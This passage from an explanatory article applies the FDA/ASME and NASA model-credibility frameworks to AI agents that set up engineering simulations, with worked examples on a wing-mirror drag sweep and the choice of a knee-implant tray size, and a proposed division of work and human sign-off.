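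2. State the context of use, meaning what the model will compute and what other evidence will help answer the question.
3. Assess the model's influence on the decision and the consequence of a wrong decision. Together they give the model risk.
4. Plan evidence to match that risk, and justify why it should be enough.
5. Collect the evidence, judge whether it is enough, and report it.

A manufacturer might validate a model against one physical sample, several samples, or enough for a statistical analysis. A medium risk could justify using several samples. The FDA recommends that manufacturers show the agency their plan before carrying it out.

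NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024) uses the same two factors in a matrix of 25 cells:

| Influence of the simulation | Negligible consequence | Minor | Moderate | Significant | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlling: it is the only evidence | green | yellow | red | red | red |
| Significant: it is the main evidence | green | yellow | yellow | red | red |
| Moderate: other evidence counts equally | green | yellow | yellow | yellow | red |
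| Minor: it gives limited support to other evidence | green | green | green | yellow | yellow |
| Negligible: it adds very little | green | green | green | green | yellow |

A minor consequence for people means first aid, a significant one severe injury, and a catastrophic one permanent disability or death. A simulation in a red cell is a clear candidate for all 43 of the standard's requirements. For a simulation in a yellow cell, the project's managers decide with NASA's technical authority how far to apply them. There is no strong reason to apply them to a simulation in a green cell. NASA lets projects adjust the levels to their own situation.

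The catastrophic column, which includes any decision that could result in a death, stays red until the simulation's influence falls to minor, and that requires test data from the real system. Reviewing the simulation more often, such as by adding a fourth checkpoint, can make it more credible, but it doesn't reduce how much the decision depends on it.

### Who answers for an agent's work

These frameworks assign responsibility to people. Under NASA's (2026) handbook for applying the standard, project managers define the acceptance criteria and a separate technical authority approves them. The managers must also name a responsible party for each requirement. Reports should include the qualifications of the developers, users and analysts, and the standard recommends including any dissenting technical opinions. A decision-maker learns more from a named dissent than from a list of approvals.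 For the tunnels, Duangsano and colleagues likewise leave the engineer responsible for the specification and the use of the result.

The guidance on the agents themselves is less clear. The NASA handbook covers AI that automates part of a simulation project, and requires teams to assess how it could affect the credibility of the results. They should also explain the risk to users, reviewers and decision-makers. But the handbook says the standard may apply less to generative AI that only supports the work, such as chatbots, and it treats some generative tools as outside its scope. An agent that writes an input file is generative AI, yet its choices can change the predicted stress. It is safer to assess such an agent as automation that affects the result (author's interpretation).

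The FDA's device guidance covers physics-based models and excludes stand-alone machine-learning models. A finite-element model should stay within that scope even if an agent wrote the input file, because the solver still computes the answer from physical equations (author's interpretation). The agency has drafted separate guidance, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making*, for AI models that themselves produce evidence about drugs. According to a summary by the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025), the draft also bases risk on influence and consequence.

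### An early design sweep

Suppose a car maker asks an agent to simulate 60 wing-mirror shapes and pick five for wind-tunnel tests. The tests will correct errors in the results for those five, but the simulation is the only evidence about the other 55, so its influence on the choice is controlling. The consequence is minor because the worst likely outcome is a mirror with slightly more drag than necessary. This puts the sweep in a yellow cell.

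Seven reviews per run would add up to 420 for the 60-run sweep, too many for anyone to do carefully. An engineer can instead review the shared setup once, before the agent starts the batch.

The most important choice to confirm is how the agent will rank the shapes. Suppose one mirror has a frontal area of 0.040 square metres and a drag coefficient of 1.06, while another has an area of 0.046 square metres and a coefficient of 1.00. Drag depends on the coefficient times the area, so the second mirror has about 8% more drag at the same speed despite its lower coefficient (author's example). An agent told to find the mirror with "the lowest drag" could rank by drag or by drag coefficient, and every run would complete either way.

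After the sweep, the engineer should look at the shortlist, the outliers and the shapes just below the cut-off. Sending one randomly chosen rejected shape to the wind tunnel also helps, because otherwise nobody would test the ranking of the rejected shapes.

### A safety submission

A tibial tray is the part of a knee implant that sits on top of the shinbone. Manufacturers make trays in several sizes and can use simulation to find the size most likely to break, then run a physical fatigue test on that size. ASME's *An Example of Assessing Computational Model Credibility* (2026) applies the V&V 40 framework to such a simulation.

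The simulation has high influence when it is used to choose which tray size to test, because it may be the only evidence for that choice. The consequence is also high, because a wrong choice could let a weaker size reach patients untested, and a broken implant can mean another operation. The simulation has less influence on judging whether the chosen tray survives the test, since the test supplies most of that evidence.

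A simplified calculation shows how an agent could choose the wrong size. Treat the tray as a flat plate, held along one edge and loaded at a distance L from it. The bending stress is

σ = 6FL/(bt²)

where F is the load, b the width and t the thickness. Suppose F is 900 newtons and both trays are 4 mm thick. The test requires the load to be further out on the larger tray, but the agent copies the small tray's distance to both (author's example).

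| Tray | Width | Required distance | Stress at the required distance | Stress with the load at 20 mm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 40 mm | 20 mm | 169 MPa | 169 MPa |
| Large | 52 mm | 28 mm | 182 MPa | 130 MPa |

The large tray has the higher stress when the load is in the right place, but the agent picks the small one when it uses the copied distance. The small tray could then pass a well-run fatigue test, and nobody would test the large one.

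The correct stresses differ by only 8%. If each has an uncertainty of 5%, the simulation can't reliably rank the two trays, and the manufacturer should test both.

The table sets out one way to divide the work in each case (author's proposal).

| | Mirror sweep | Tibial tray |
|---|---|---|
| The agent may do without asking | create shapes, mesh them, run them, repair numerical failures and rank the results | draft the model, run the approved cases and prepare the evidence |
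| The agent must stop before | changing the air speed, turbulence model or ranking rule | changing anything in the approved plan or model |
| Values to confirm | air speed, surrounding car body, reference area, ranking rule and accepted mesh error | geometry of every size, material data, clamped area, load and its position, where to read the stress, and accepted error |
| Evidence | a three-mesh study on the most demanding shape, and wind-tunnel tests of the shortlist | tests of the solver code, an estimate of the numerical error, and comparison with measurements on real trays |
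| Sign-off | one engineer, before the batch and again on the shortlist | the analyst, an independent engineer, and the person responsible for the submission |

For the tray, the independent engineer should work out the load position for each size from the drawings and the test standard before opening the agent's model. A reviewer who sees 20 mm in both files before doing this may assume it was chosen deliberately.
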